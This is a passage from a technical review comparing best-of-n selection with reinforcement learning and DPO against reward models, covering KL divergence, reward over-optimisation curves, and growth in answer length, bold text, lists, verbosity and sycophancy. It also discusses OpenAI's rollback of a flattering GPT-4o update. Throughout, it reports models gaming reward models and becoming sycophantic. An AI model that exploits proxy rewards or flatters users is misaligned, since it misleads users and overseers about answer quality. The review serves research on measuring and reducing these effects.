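These figures assume that scores vary by the same amount on every prompt. Best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations on every prompt, whether the candidates' scores differ by ten points or a hundredth of a point. Training with β = 1 raises it by 2 standard deviations on a prompt where the standard deviation is 2 points, but by only 0.5 where it is half a point. In the length example, best-of-16 adds 32 words to the average answer on both prompts, while training adds 36 on one and 9 on the other. Training therefore amplifies a trait most on prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely.

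Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with exponential weighting on their pools of 8,192 answers. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a much larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. The highest quality each method could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n and 99.1% for exponential weighting.

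This suggests that the choice of weights matters little for how quality depends on the amount of preference data. The experiment didn't measure whether the two methods favour different traits. It also reweighted existing answers instead of training a model, so it couldn't produce answers outside the pools.

### Rare answers and habits

Best-of-n leaves the base policy unchanged, and the selected answers' distribution has a KL divergence from that policy of at most log n, which is 5.5 nats at n = 256. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the model the previous one produced.

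As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, training can make an answer common even if sampling would almost never find it. Suppose a trait appears in one answer in a million, and training raises its share to 50% while changing nothing else. The KL divergence from the original model is 6.2 nats, the same as for best-of-n with about 1,360 candidates. Even if the reward model always ranked answers with the trait first, best-of-n with that many candidates would return one only 0.14% of the time.

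Training can also carry a habit from one prompt to another. The same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so an update that makes tables more likely on one prompt may make them more likely on others. The ideal formula leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately. Best-of-n, by contrast, can't add tables on prompts where the base policy never uses them.

An RL-trained policy may also write answers on which reward models are less reliable. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post at regular intervals during training and ranked them with many reward models. The rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the reward models came from different pretraining runs. A best-of-n experiment can't test a reward model on answers that only the trained policy would write.

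### Gao and colleagues' reward curves

Gao and colleagues published the standard comparison of the two methods in 2022. They used GPT-3 models, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimised against the smaller models using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tracked the larger model's score, which they called the gold reward.

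With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, but the best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b), while the reinforcement learning curve bends more gently. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

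Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise it. This is surprising because exponential weighting, the ideal result of training, gives the highest possible average score for a given KL divergence. Real training evidently falls well short of that ideal. Some changes increase KL divergence without affecting the score. For example, switching from British to American spelling in every answer could raise a model's KL divergence a lot with no change in reward.

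An RL-trained policy at 6 nats may therefore have undergone much less useful optimisation than best-of-n at 6 nats. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same score from the smaller reward model. Reinforcement learning at first produced less gold reward for a given rise in that score, but its gold reward eventually reached a higher peak.

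A KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence in these experiments. Its effect was mainly the same as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The researchers didn't measure traits. They report that in other experiments with the same kind of prompts, optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. They suggest that longer answers may always be better in the reward model's training data, so it learns to favour length even when extra length no longer helps.

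### Which experiments make a fair comparison

To isolate the effect of the method, an experiment has to use the same reward model and base policy for selection and training, and measure the same trait under both. The table includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), although it isn't strictly reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, which here came from the base policy and were ranked by a reward model.

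| Experiment | Same reward | Same base policy | Measured for both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, PPO | Yes | Yes | Reward |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, PPO | Yes | Yes | Reward and win rates |
| Aouad and colleagues, ideal weights | Yes | Yes | Reward |
| Zhang and colleagues, offline DPO on a chat model | Yes | Yes | Bold text and lists |
| Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO and PPO | Yes | No | Bold text and lists |
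| Singhal and colleagues, PPO | No | Yes | Length and win rates |
| *BiasReducer*, GRPO | Yes | Yes | Length, verbosity and quality |

Only two of these experiments measured traits with both the reward and the base policy held fixed. *BiasReducer* is one of them, but it has no best-of-n result at n = 1.

### Length after PPO

Singhal and colleagues asked how much of PPO's improvement in reward came from longer answers. They grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared each group's average reward before and after training. Improvement within a group can't come from added length, except for differences of less than 20 tokens.

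| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after PPO | Reward gain due to length, PPO | Reward gain due to length, best-of-n (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 98% | 52% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 47% | 30% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 73% | 45% |

The last column is an estimate that assumes length and reward are jointly normal. Under that assumption, the share of best-of-n's reward gain that comes from length is the square of their correlation, at any n. On all three datasets, length appears to account for more of PPO's reward gain than it would for best-of-n's. The estimate uses correlations within prompts, but the length groups mix answers to different prompts, so small differences between the columns mean little. The gap on WebGPT is large. PPO added 130 tokens on that dataset, and under the same formula best-of-n would need billions of candidates to add as many.

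PPO doesn't always lengthen answers more than best-of-n selection does. On RLCD, PPO's answers average 94 tokens, slightly fewer than the 98 that the formula predicts for best-of-8.

When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty on WebGPT, answers averaged 120 tokens instead of 230. The reward gain was also smaller, but 85% of it still came from length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) similarly found that, among models trained with methods such as DPO, smaller models and those with a tighter KL limit relied more on simple features such as length.

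Singhal and colleagues also trained models with PPO on a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. This is nearly the reinforcement learning equivalent of selecting the longest of eight answers.

| Dataset | Longest of 8: tokens | Longest of 8: win rate | PPO on length: tokens | PPO on length: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 141 | 48% | 118 | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 249 | 57% | 252 | 59% |
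| RLCD | 117 | 52% | 98 | 64% |

The win rates are against the base policy, as judged by language models simulating human annotators. On WebGPT and RLCD, training produced shorter answers than selection but won more often, so it must have changed something besides length. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and led the model to write more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the trained models' win rates were 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Selection and training can have different side effects even when they optimize for almost the same trait.

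### Bold text and lists after DPO and PPO

In their best-controlled comparison, Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train the chat model from their best-of-n experiment, with the same kinds of reward model. They trained on the best and worst of five sampled answers per prompt. All four trained models used more bold text and lists than the base policy, as the selected answers did. Best-of-n therefore correctly predicted the direction of change for both traits, even with the reward model trained on filtered data.

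Their other experiment started from a model that hardly ever used bold text. It used the reward model that favoured both bold and lists. Offline DPO drew all of its training answers from the starting model. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds and drew new answers from the latest model in each round. PPO also trained on new answers from the model it was updating.

| Model | Bold text | Lists | Length-controlled win rate |
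|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Bold text became about 70 times as common with iterative DPO and 60 times as common with PPO. The starting rate of 0.37% is uncertain, because it would be three of AlpacaEval's 805 answers. Even so, methods that repeatedly sample from the updated model clearly increased the use of bold text much more than offline DPO did.

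Repeated sampling probably explains much of this. If 0.37% of answers to every prompt contained bold text, a pool of five would include one only 1.8% of the time, so bold text would seldom appear in offline DPO's training pairs. Once a round of training makes bold text more common, the next round has many more examples to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues found that the first round of iterative DPO, with 20,000 pairs, produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with 60,000. The extra formatting in later rounds therefore came more from fresh samples than from additional data.

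Bold text grew much faster than lists in this experiment, but the two grew by similar amounts in their best-of-n experiment. That experiment started from the chat model, which already used both often, so the difference may come from the base policy rather than the method.

The trained models also improved in length-controlled comparisons judged by GPT-4. Some of the gain may come from better answers, but some may come from GPT-4's bias toward bold text and lists.

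### Verbosity and sycophancy after GRPO

*BiasReducer* trained its two base policies with GRPO, using the same original and edited reward models as in its best-of-n experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the trained models' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Base policy | Training | Words | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 274 | 53% | 6% | 4.24 |
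| Qwen3-4B | Original reward | 331 | 74% | 8% | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited reward | 285 | 58% | 4% | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 301 | 66% | 6% | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original reward | 318 | 70% | 11% | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited reward | 291 | 55% | 3% | 4.01 |

Training on the original reward lengthened Qwen3-4B's answers by 21%, with almost no gain in rated quality. The model's verbosity rose from 53% to 74%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. For Llama-3.2-3B, length and verbosity both increased only slightly.

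Best-of-n predicted the effect of editing the reward model quite well. With reinforcement learning, the original reward led to answers that were 46 words longer than those from the edited reward for Qwen3-4B and 27 words longer for Llama-3.2-3B. With best-of-256, the differences were 37 and 42 words. The original reward also led to more needless verbosity under both methods. A developer choosing between these two reward models would have reached the same conclusion from either method.

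Predicting the total change is harder. Training on the original reward lengthened both models' answers, whereas selection may have shortened them. The effect of selection is uncertain because the best-of-n result at n = 1 is missing.

The sycophancy results are weaker evidence. After training on the original reward, one model gave 8 sycophantic answers in 100 and the other gave 11, up from 6, and chance could explain both increases. *BiasReducer* doesn't report sycophancy for best-of-n, so the two methods can't be compared on this measure.

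In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of release because it was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that post-training gave too much weight to short-term preferences. The case supports the idea that training on user approval can encourage agreement, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings. It's also unclear what best-of-n would have done with the same rewards.

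### When best-of-n is a fair preview

Best-of-n should predict the direction of a trait best when training is brief and the trait already varies among the answers to most prompts. Under weak training, the drift of a yes/no trait is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × reward tilt,

where p is the trait's starting rate. The tilt usually predicts the direction under best-of-2 as well, unless a few answers have extreme scores.

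When scores are nearly equal, selection can exaggerate what training will do. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are in bold and score 0.05 points higher than otherwise identical plain ones. Best-of-16 returns a bold answer more than 99.9% of the time. Ideal training with β = 1 raises the share of bold answers only from 50% to 51%.

Best-of-n results can also give false reassurance about what reinforcement learning will produce. A trait found in one answer in 10,000 appears in only 0.16% of pools of 16 answers, but training may eventually make it common, especially if training is long or repeated over several rounds. The two methods can also change a trait in opposite directions. With Claude 2's reward model, one kind of sycophancy fell under best-of-n but rose during reinforcement learning, although the starting models weren't the same.

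A developer can check for some of these problems without generating more answers by applying both the best-of-n weights and the exponential weights to the same candidate pool. This shows whether the size of the scores matters. If the two sets of weights give different drifts, best-of-n poorly predicts the results of even ideal training. The exponential estimate is reliable only when many answers have non-negligible weight, so a strong β requires a large pool.

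A short training run can then reveal effects that the developer couldn't predict by reweighting samples. Because equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation, the developer should compare the trained model with best-of-n at the same average reward score. If scores follow a bell curve and training raises the average by one standard deviation, the right comparison is roughly best-of-4. If best-of-4 then used lists in 15% of its answers and the trained model used them in 50%, training would have increased list use far more than selection did.
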